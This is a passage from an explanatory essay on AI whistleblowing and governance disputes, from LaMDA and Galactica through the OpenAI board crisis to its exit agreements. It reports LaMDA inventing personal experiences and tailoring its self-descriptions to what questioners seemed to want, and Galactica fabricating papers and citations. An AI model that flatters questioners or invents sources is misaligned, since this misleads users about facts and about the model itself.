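The fear of misuse made more sense for later models. In 2019, Solaiman and colleagues had warned that an easy public interface for producing text in bulk would be a "substantial threat", because unskilled people could use it. OpenAI opened a commercial interface to GPT-3 in 2020, but kept the model on its own servers, where it could monitor customers. In May 2024, the company reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that used its models, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them.

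Unlike in the other cases, the warning about GPT-2 came from its developer, OpenAI, and nobody risked a job by giving it. OpenAI also decided which outsiders could study the full model and on what legal terms, so its critics could not easily check whether the danger was real. A company that warns about its own product may be both acting cautiously and promoting the product, and the public can't tell how much of each it is doing without independent access to the model.

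### LaMDA: a claim that a chatbot could feel

Blake Lemoine was a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. His job was to test whether LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot, produced discriminatory or hateful language, according to BBC's *Blake Lemoine* (2022). He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. In April 2022 he gave senior executives a document containing an edited interview with the chatbot.

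Lemoine (2022) was open about the weak method behind *Is LaMDA Sentient?*. He and a collaborator combined nine conversations into one, shortened them, moved some exchanges and reworded some of their own questions. They said they left LaMDA's answers verbatim, and they linked to the full transcripts. But many of the questions were leading. Near the start, Lemoine told the chatbot he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and it answered, "Absolutely."

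Some of LaMDA's answers could not have been true, including its claims that it enjoyed time with family and meditated every day. Lemoine asked why it made up such stories, citing an earlier one about being in a classroom, and it replied that it was trying to empathise. A program trained on human dialogue would probably produce sentences like these whether or not it felt anything.

Nitasha Tiku, the *Washington Post* reporter who broke the story, asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, and it said no. Lemoine told her that she got a robot's answer because she had treated LaMDA like a robot. If he was right, LaMDA's statements about itself depended on what the questioner seemed to want, so they could not be evidence either way.

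In the document, which was more cautious than the headlines, Lemoine conceded that he could not settle the question and asked Google to study it scientifically. He went further in conversation, telling executives that LaMDA was like a child of seven or eight, and he wanted the company to ask for its consent before experimenting on it, Deccan Herald reported. He based this belief on his religion and accused the human resources department of discriminating against him for it. He also said staff there had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked whether he had recently seen a psychiatrist.

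Google placed Lemoine on paid leave on 6 June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality policy. He said that the day before, he had given a US senator's office documents that he described as evidence of religious discrimination at the company. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’*, reports that Google also objected to his contact with members of the House Judiciary Committee and to his attempt to hire a lawyer for the chatbot, LaMDA. According to Lodewick (2022), in *Google’s suspended AI engineer corrects the record*, Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and he had only made the introduction. He published his interview with LaMDA after the story broke.

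Google dismissed him on 22 July. It called his claims "wholly unfounded" and said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews and that the company had spent months discussing his concerns with him. It also said he had persistently violated employment and data security policies. CNN (2022) reported that he was taking legal advice.

Nearly all the specialists who commented agreed with Google about the chatbot. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of LLMs, called the claim "nonsense on stilts". Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, compared Lemoine to a dog that hears a gramophone and thinks its master is inside. Experts disagreed over who had misled him. Miles Brundage of OpenAI saw the episode as a warning that people tend to confuse intelligence with consciousness, but did not think OpenAI's statements had contributed to it. Emily Bender mocked that answer. Kahn noted that OpenAI's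 chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had written four months earlier that large models might be "slightly conscious".

Philosophers have since taken the question of whether language models could be conscious more seriously than Lemoine's evidence. David Chalmers argued in 2023 that the LLMs of that time were probably not conscious but that their successors might be. Anthropic began a research programme on the welfare of its models in 2025, and neither his argument nor its research relies on a chatbot's answers to leading questions.

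Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA, but that does not show that Google treated him fairly. Many whistleblower laws protect a report that the worker reasonably believed, even if it turns out to be mistaken. If companies could freely punish every mistaken warning, employees would wait until they were certain, and in safety work that can be too late. A dismissal is also not evidence that the warning was correct. Kahn thought that Lemoine's story attracted so much attention partly because Google had already forced out Gebru and Mitchell.

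Google appears to have handled the sentience claim fairly well. It had ethicists and engineers review the evidence, told Lemoine their conclusion and kept him on for months while he argued with the company. It suspended him only after he took material outside the company, and it cited confidentiality both then and when it dismissed him. His complaint of religious discrimination is harder to assess. Like Gebru's, it may have had legal protection, and Google suspended him one day after he approached the senator's office. Google could reply that he had also disclosed product information, which the discrimination complaint didn't require. The public record does not show exactly what he handed over or how Google treated other employees who leaked, so retaliation for that complaint is possible but unproven.

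Gebru and Mitchell had warned Google that people might believe its chatbots were sentient, as Lemoine later did. Bove (2023) reported in *The fired Google engineer who thought its A.I. could be sentient* that Lemoine went on to warn that chatbots could manipulate their users. Researchers can test that claim without knowing whether chatbots are sentient, because it concerns their effect on people.

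### Galactica: three days online

Meta released Galactica, an LLM for scientists, on 15 November 2022. It had up to 120 billion parameters, and its training data included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat (2023), Meta advertised that the model could summarise research, solve mathematical problems, write encyclopedia articles and annotate molecules. Anyone could try it on a public website.

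Users soon found that Galactica invented facts and sources. *MIT Technology Review* reported that it had made up papers, attributed them to real authors, and written an encyclopedia entry on the history of bears in space. *Ars Technica* reported that users could also get it to describe the benefits of eating crushed glass. Less obvious errors were more worrying. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, asked it about subjects he knew well and said that every answer was wrong or biased but sounded authoritative.

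His complaint was the core of the critics' case, and it applied the "Stochastic Parrots" warning about fluent text to science. Galactica could reproduce a paper's citations and formulas without the research behind them, so a student or busy reviewer might accept a false paper that an expert in the subject would reject. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, described the output as vaguely plausible but ultimately nonsensical. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* also mentioned reports of racist and dangerous text.

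Meta had warned on the website that language models can "hallucinate", or present invented information as fact, and told users to verify the model's output. But its advertising encouraged people to rely on the system for the tasks it performed unreliably. Meta took down the demonstration on 17 November but left the model's code available, as The Conversation noted.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had promoted Galactica on Twitter as a tool that would write a paper with references and formulas. When critics objected, he compared it to driver assistance in a car, which reduces effort but leaves the driver in charge. After the withdrawal he wrote, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" He had a point about users who asked for nonsense and got it, but his answer doesn't deal with Black, who had asked ordinary questions in his own field.

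OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, less than two weeks after Meta withdrew its model for science. ChatGPT also invented facts and references, but it stayed online and became one of the fastest-growing consumer products on record. OpenAI had presented it as a general chatbot, so users may have expected less accuracy than from Meta's model. LeCun suggested another reason in January 2023, saying that Google and Meta both had "a lot to lose" by releasing systems that make things up. If he was right, public criticism restrained companies with established reputations more than it restrained OpenAI, whose success then gave those companies a reason to take the risk.

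Later evidence supports both sides in part. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Dmitry Kobak and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from the frequency of words that LLMs overuse, that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 involved an LLM. Scientists evidently wanted the kind of help LeCun had described. But in January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, reported about 100 fabricated citations in some 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The reviewers had missed them, which is the failure Galactica's critics had feared.

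### The pause letter

In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, released an open letter protesting the whole race to build larger models. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to develop shared safety rules.

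More than 1,000 people had signed when the letter became public, and the total later passed 30,000. The signers included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and Elon Musk, who was setting up his own AI company at the time. The institute did not check the early signatures properly, and some were false. LeCun's name appeared on the list, but he said he had not signed and disagreed with the premise.

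The letter quoted a statement OpenAI had made a month earlier, that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems. The signatories answered that the point had come. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded in April at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed that safety standards had to rise with capability, but said the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". An early version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Altman said the company was not and would not for some time, but that it was building other things on top of GPT-4 that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

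No major laboratory announced a pause in response. The signatories had asked everyone to stop together because any company that stopped alone would have given its competitors a six-month advantage, but they had no way to make anyone comply. Supporters could still claim some success in drawing public attention to the subject.

### Present harms and loss of control

The sharpest criticism of the letter came from people who also wanted to restrain the companies. The letter's first footnote cited "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks. "Stochastic Parrots" had argued nearly the opposite, that people were wrong to see intelligence in fluent text. Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and Mitchell, the paper's four listed authors, published a reply on 31 March.

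They objected to the letter's concern with hypothetical "powerful digital minds". They said AI was already causing harm, and that this harm came from the decisions of people and companies. They named worker exploitation, data taken without permission, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought its "fearmongering" overshadowed those proposals. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and document their models, and making them liable for what their products did.

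Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that short-term and long-term risks both deserved attention, and that citing a paper did not imply its authors endorsed the letter. The signatories had asked about propaganda and lost jobs as well as losing control of civilisation. They had also proposed liability for harm caused by AI, so the two groups' remedies overlapped more than their arguments did.

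People often call critics of present harms "AI ethics" and critics worried about losing control of AI "AI safety", though either name could apply to both groups. The first group starts from documented cases and wants the companies responsible to answer for them. Many in this group think that predictions of superhuman AI are speculative and serve as advertising, since saying a product might end civilisation makes it sound powerful. The second group starts from the companies' stated aim of building systems more capable than people. Nobody has shown how to control such a system reliably, and a first serious failure might be irreversible, so this group thinks it reckless to wait for documented cases.

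Some of the people who have made these warnings can fairly be accused of advertising. In May 2023 Altman and other chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies kept building larger models. But Bengio and Russell were university professors with no comparable product to sell. A speaker's interest also does not settle whether a danger is real, as the case of GPT-2 had already shown.

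Relations between the groups were poor for some time. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI risk, told CNN in May 2023 that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, criticised him for not supporting Gebru and Mitchell when they took real risks. A 2024 paper by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics. Their opponents replied that an idea's history doesn't show whether it is false, and that the paper grouped people who disagree with one another.

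Others tried to cover both kinds of risk. The staff who signed the right-to-warn letter in 2024 listed entrenched inequality and misinformation alongside loss of control. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired for about 30 governments, had sections on bias, privacy and labour markets as well as systems that might escape human control.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the dispute, whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they report that people who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Participants were generally more concerned about the immediate harms throughout. The experiments measured the opinions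 of ordinary readers. The two groups may still be competing for research funding and legislators' time, which are more limited than a reader's capacity for worry.

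## Helen Toner's paper and the OpenAI board, 2023

Unlike the signatories of the pause letter, who could not make any company comply, Helen Toner had formal power over OpenAI as a member of its board, which she had joined in 2021. She was also director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, a rival company. In November she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within five days Altman had his job back and Toner had agreed to leave the board.

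OpenAI's board governed a non-profit that controlled a profit-making company. The board's duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora, were independent and held no OpenAI equity. Any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive.

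### What the paper said

*Decoding Intentions*, which Toner wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, is mainly about how governments can judge what other governments and companies mean to do with AI. Anyone can promise to be careful, so the three authors looked for what they call costly signals. CSET, which published the paper, defines these as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. Suppose a company promises to let outsiders test a model before release. The promise is worth little if nobody would notice a breach, but more if the company has made it publicly and would lose customers by breaking it. The authors describe four ways to make a signal costly:

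- Tying hands: making a public commitment, for example to test models, so that breaking it does damage.
- Sunk costs: accepting a cost from the start, such as building test facilities.
- Instalment costs: accepting a cost that falls due in the future, such as continuing verification of a system.
- Reducible costs: paying up front for something that may later repay the expense, such as a model whose workings are easier to interpret.

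One of the paper's three case studies covers companies that release LLMs. OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing the model's risks and the company's tests. Toner and her co-authors wrote that researchers thought well of it, but that it had apparently done less to convince people of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had intended ChatGPT as a modest "research preview" of a model that its customers already used. Its success alarmed competitors, who tried to speed up or bypass their own safety and ethics reviews. Google, for example, created a "green lane" for faster approval. Toner and her co-authors also mentioned criticism of OpenAI over copyright, the working conditions of data labelers, and safeguards that users could evade.

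The paper was more favourable to Anthropic. It said the company had delayed its chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similarly capable product, giving up revenue to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. The paper classed this as an instalment cost, but the delay fits CSET's definition only loosely, since the paper doesn't describe a promise that Anthropic would have suffered for breaking. The delay is better understood as a sacrifice that a company indifferent to safety would have had no reason to make. But companies also delay products that aren't ready, and outsiders could not easily check which motive mattered more.

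The paper's criticism of OpenAI was fairly mild. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, called the paper a trifle and thought its harshest claim, that ChatGPT had set off a race, was plainly true.

### Altman's objection

The *New York Times* interviewed more than 25 people about what followed. Its article also appeared in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Altman called Toner and told her the paper "could cause problems". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI's data collection at the time. Toner replied that the paper was academic, but offered to write the board an apology, and Altman accepted. He later emailed OpenAI executives that he had reprimanded her and that he and Toner disagreed about the damage. He wrote that any criticism from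 a director "carries a lot of weight". Senior staff, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her.

Altman had a reasonable point about the weight of a director's words, and Toner could have raised her concerns in the boardroom. One reader of Mowshowitz's post could not imagine any board tolerating public criticism from a member. Others replied that directors of a non-profit may question in public whether it is keeping to its mission, and that a researcher's praise for an organisation is credible only if the researcher is also free to criticise it. OpenAI had also chosen a working AI policy researcher as a director, so it should have expected her to write about AI companies.

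The more serious allegation, made to the *Times* by people with knowledge of the conversations, is that Altman then called other directors and said McCauley wanted Toner off the board. When the directors asked McCauley, she said this was "absolutely false". An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. According to the TechCrunch report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, McCauley later testified that Altman had lied to another director about her intentions. Only the people on those calls know what Altman said, though McCauley could speak with authority about her own wishes.

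Charles Duhigg of *The New Yorker* heard a milder version, in which some directors thought Altman had tried to manipulate them into removing Toner, as Ars Technica recounts in *New report illuminates why OpenAI board said Altman "was not consistently candid"*. A person familiar with Altman's view told Duhigg that Altman had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not manipulated anyone. It therefore seems fairly well established that Altman wanted Toner removed, but whether he lied to achieve it remains disputed.

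### Five days in November

On 16 November Sutskever and the three independent directors voted on a 15-minute video call to dismiss Altman. They told him the next day and removed Brockman as chairman. They had kept the plan secret because they feared Altman would rally his supporters against them. The board said in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It gave no examples, and OpenAI's outside lawyer had advised the directors to limit what they said.

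About 15 executives demanded details that afternoon. The directors said that Altman had lied but that they couldn't elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it could not be the board's duty to let the company die. Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Her position was defensible for a director of a non-profit, but telling it to people whose jobs were at stake was a serious mistake. Toner also said that an OpenAI lawyer had told her she would breach her fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in an organisation's interests, if she did not resign immediately. Robison (2023) reports in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that she called this an intimidation tactic.

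Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, supported Altman. Late on 19 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory, and invited their colleagues to join. OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft. They demanded that every director resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone, according to the text of the letter in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

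On 20 November, Fortune (2023) counted signatures from more than 500 of about 700 employees. By the end of that day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They included Sutskever, who wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive without a seat on the board and accepted an independent investigation. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. In messages OpenAI published, Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for their work on the agreement, and Taylor welcomed a non-voting observer from Microsoft.

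### Why the directors acted

Toner said in December 2023 that the board had dismissed Altman over trust, not AI safety, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work. In a podcast interview the following May, described in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024), she accused him of withholding information for years, misrepresenting events at the company and in some cases "outright lying to the board". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She also said that after her paper came out, Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board, when they were already seriously discussing his dismissal.

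The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. Toner's own paper had described the launch as a low-key preview of existing technology, and Taylor and Summers made much the same point in reply to her. But a board that learns of a launch from social media cannot easily supervise it, even if the company expects the launch to be modest.

Other witnesses testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which the company also subpoenaed outside critics. Musk, a co-founder, claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in 2026. In recorded testimony, Toner said that the dismissal began with Sutskever, who had contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. She described a "pattern of behavior" rather than a single decisive act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had been considering the problem for about a year (Bloomberg Government,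 *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). He had also accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a memo, which Mowshowitz (2025) discusses.

Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, complained in testimony of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley spoke of a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, 2026).

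Altman denied all this. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*. Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified under oath that he had lied to or misled them. Altman said he did not know what they had said but did not agree, The Mendocino Voice reported.

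Four similar accounts under oath are strong evidence that senior colleagues had stopped trusting Altman. They are weaker evidence that he told any particular lie, because the witnesses had partly relied on one another. Mowshowitz, drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* article, writes in *OpenAI #12* that much of the board's information came from Murati and that the directors felt unable to reveal this. Three of the four witnesses had voted to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever and Murati later founded rival companies. The verdict did not settle whether the directors had been right about Altman. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but those claims concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit.

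The paper played a limited part in the board's conflict with Altman. Sutskever's doubts were months old when it appeared, and the directors had other grievances. They had clashed with Altman over who should fill three empty board seats, and they suspected he was withholding information about a project to make AI chips with Middle Eastern investors. The paper mattered mainly because of how Altman reacted to it. The directors usually depended on others to tell them what he had said inside the company, but they could check his alleged claim about McCauley by asking her.

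### What the law firm found

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the crisis. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024. They found that the previous board had dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. They said that worries about the safety or security of its products had not prompted the decision, and neither had the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

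The lawyers also concluded that the board's public statement had accurately described its decision and the reasons for it. They faulted the directors for acting in a hurry, with no warning to key stakeholders, no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond.

These findings don't settle whether Altman lied. If his conduct did not mandate removal, the directors could lawfully have kept him or dismissed him. The lawyers confirmed that the directors had given their real reasons, which doesn't mean those reasons were true. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot tell whether WilmerHale took a view on particular statements. Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

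The board's concerns about trust and safety partly overlapped. TechCrunch's trial report lists a deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags, and McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of another model, GPT-4 Turbo. Even if the directors did not think any product was dangerous, as WilmerHale found, they may have worried that they would not hear about a dangerous one in time.

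After the review, the new board declared full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. It also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

### Formal power against shares and investors

The four directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI depended on researchers who could leave and on computing power that Microsoft supplied. Many employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investor, had been preparing to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. The independent directors held no equity, which kept the share price from affecting their judgement, but nobody else with influence over the outcome was in that position. Microsoft's offer of jobs then made it easy for employees to carry out their threat to resign.

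Nobody can tell from the number of signatures how many people signed for the money. Some employees were loyal to Altman or angry that the board would not explain itself, and once most of their colleagues had signed, refusing would have stood out. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified that she had understood Altman's return to be the best way to keep the company from falling apart. An employee could believe that and still share the directors' doubts about him.

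Mowshowitz argued that the board's only real powers were to hire and fire the chief executive and to choose new directors, so it had no moderate way to restrain Altman. Some of his readers disagreed, suggesting that the directors could have filled the empty seats with allies or put their complaints to the full board before voting. Mowshowitz expected that Altman would have fought the appointment of allies too. The case does not prove that a board in this position must lose, because this one might have prevailed if it had given the staff examples, secured Murati's public support and spoken to Microsoft beforehand.

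Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* in May 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Their experience supports this, but it is one case, and the directors' own mistakes contributed to the result.

The case is also poor evidence of what happens to a director who only publishes criticism. Trying to remove Toner because of her paper would be attempted retaliation in the ordinary sense, though Altman could say that he objected to a director harming the company during a federal investigation. But she was still on the board in November, and lost her seat in the settlement that followed her vote against him. She kept her post at Georgetown and owned no OpenAI shares, so she could give her account to a newspaper within weeks. Employees who left OpenAI at that time had more to lose by speaking, because its exit agreements put their vested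 equity at risk.

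## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the terms secret, so outsiders could not tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. The arrangement relied on two documents, one that governed the equity from the start and another that most employees saw only when they left.

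### What a leaver had to sign

Equity made up most of an employee's pay. Business Insider reported a flat base salary of $300,000 and a yearly grant of about $500,000 in profit participation units, a form of equity that pays a share of future profits. Employees held their units through a chain of holding companies. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three. Anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims, or OpenAI would cancel all their units, including the vested ones.

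A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events. An employee who read the equity agreement carefully would have had little reason to expect other terms, but OpenAI had reserved the right to decide what the release contained.

OpenAI (2024) sent leavers an exit letter with the release attached. Suppose that an engineer's last day was 1 April. The letter told her that she had to sign a release within 60 days, by 31 May, to keep her vested units. But the release itself became void if she did not sign it within seven days, by 8 April. By signing, she agreed to:

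- give up every legal claim against OpenAI that the law allowed her to waive, including claims of retaliation and whistleblowing
- make no disparaging or derogatory statement about OpenAI, its officers or its investors that was likely to harm the company's reputation, with no exception for true statements and no end date
- keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family, and take responsibility if one of them talked
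- hand back the equity if OpenAI proved a breach, and pay damages and legal costs
- take any dispute to private arbitration instead of a court.

She could still file complaints with government agencies and give them information. She also kept her right under US labour law to act with other employees over working conditions.

In return, OpenAI let her keep the vested units and offered nothing else. Non-disparagement clauses are common in severance deals, but the company normally pays extra for the employee's silence. OpenAI's departing employees were, in effect, agreeing to silence just to keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told the news site Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

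Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who obtained the documents, also saw emails in which OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign quickly. When one asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative replied that the release had to be signed within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". The representative added that the company was "just doing things by the book".

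Most people signed. When one man refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff could sell their units only in tender offers, which were sales the company organised. The equity agreement let the company choose who could take part. A person shut out of every sale would still own the units but might never get any money for them. OpenAI could therefore have made someone's equity nearly worthless while truthfully saying that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

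The equity agreement also let OpenAI buy out a former employee at any time for what it called fair market value. The company could force a former employee out of the scheme and cancel their units if it decided in good faith that their continued membership would materially harm its interests. A former employee who had not signed an exit agreement and criticised OpenAI would have had reason to worry about either power.

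### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose work included forecasting AI progress. A *New York Times* article from June 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, gives the fullest account of why he left. He had once expected artificial general intelligence around 2050. By 2024 he put the chance of its arrival by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. In 2023 he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He said that Altman claimed to agree but that little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling his team in an email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

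Kokotajlo refused to sign the release. He told the *Times* that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, while *Time* puts it at about $2 million. He wrote online that it was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth, so on the lower estimate, losing it would have left them with at most about $300,000. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he said he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still prevented him from disclosing everything he knew.

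When he refused to sign, he had no promise that he would keep his vested units. OpenAI later promised not to cancel anyone's, whether or not they had signed, so he seems to have lost nothing.

Kokotajlo also complained that Microsoft had skipped a safety review. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board" that was supposed to review new models before release. Kokotajlo, who had the story second-hand, said that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine containing the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article came out, Microsoft reversed itself and told the newspaper that some tests had used an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed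 them first. This confirmed Kokotajlo's claim about the missing review, though nobody has shown that the tests did serious harm.

### What Altman and his executives knew

Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May 2024. Altman apologised on X the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for the delay.

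On 22 May Vox published documents that made these statements harder to believe. Altman had signed the equity agreement, with its 60-day clause, on 10 April 2023. His signature appeared three times on one page. As OpenAI's general counsel, Kwon had signed the exit letter, which plainly stated the threat to vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. Piper also published wording from a release dated 29 April 2024, so OpenAI was apparently still using the terms after its executives had noticed them. OpenAI did not directly answer when Vox asked how the clauses had entered the equity agreement without Altman's knowledge.

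Gizmodo reported that the documents suggested Altman did know. His signature on the equity agreement shows that he approved the power to cancel equity, but not that he knew how his staff used it to obtain non-disparagement promises, which the agreement never mentioned. The agreement ran to more than 50 pages of legal text, with the release clause on page 51, and chief executives often sign such documents on their lawyers' advice without reading every page. Kwon's position was weaker, because his letter was short and he was the company's top lawyer.

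Altman's claim that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested units may well be true, as no former employee seems to have reported losing any. But the company didn't need to cancel units if the threat of doing so got people to sign. Former employees who had signed also could not have safely supported the directors who accused Altman of dishonesty in November 2023, though nobody has shown that any of them wanted to.

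### The release of former staff

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered questions about the contracts at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI sent former employees a memo, seen by CNBC, promising not to cancel their vested units or enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms they had signed. The company also said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson said.

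OpenAI made an exception for "mutual" clauses, in which the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore reported that the company was releasing a majority of past employees. Those who had negotiated mutual terms were probably fairly senior, and some may have known a lot about the company. OpenAI did not say how many people had such terms.

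The memo also did not mention tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change. This statement did not rule out excluding someone who had refused to sign. In June OpenAI said it would apply the same sales limits to current and former staff, but it still organised the sales.

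Anthropic, which Helen Toner's paper had praised for its restraint, was then accused on the forum LessWrong of using similar secret terms. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, replied in early July 2024. He confirmed that Anthropic had included non-disparagement clauses by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

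Neel Nanda, a researcher who had left Anthropic in 2022, disputed that description. He said his agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention that it existed, though the company had since released him. Anthropic's practice was milder than OpenAI's, because nobody risked losing equity they had already earned. The effect on the public was similar, since people reading a former employee's praise of Anthropic could not know whether that person was free to criticise it.

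### Why Leike resigned

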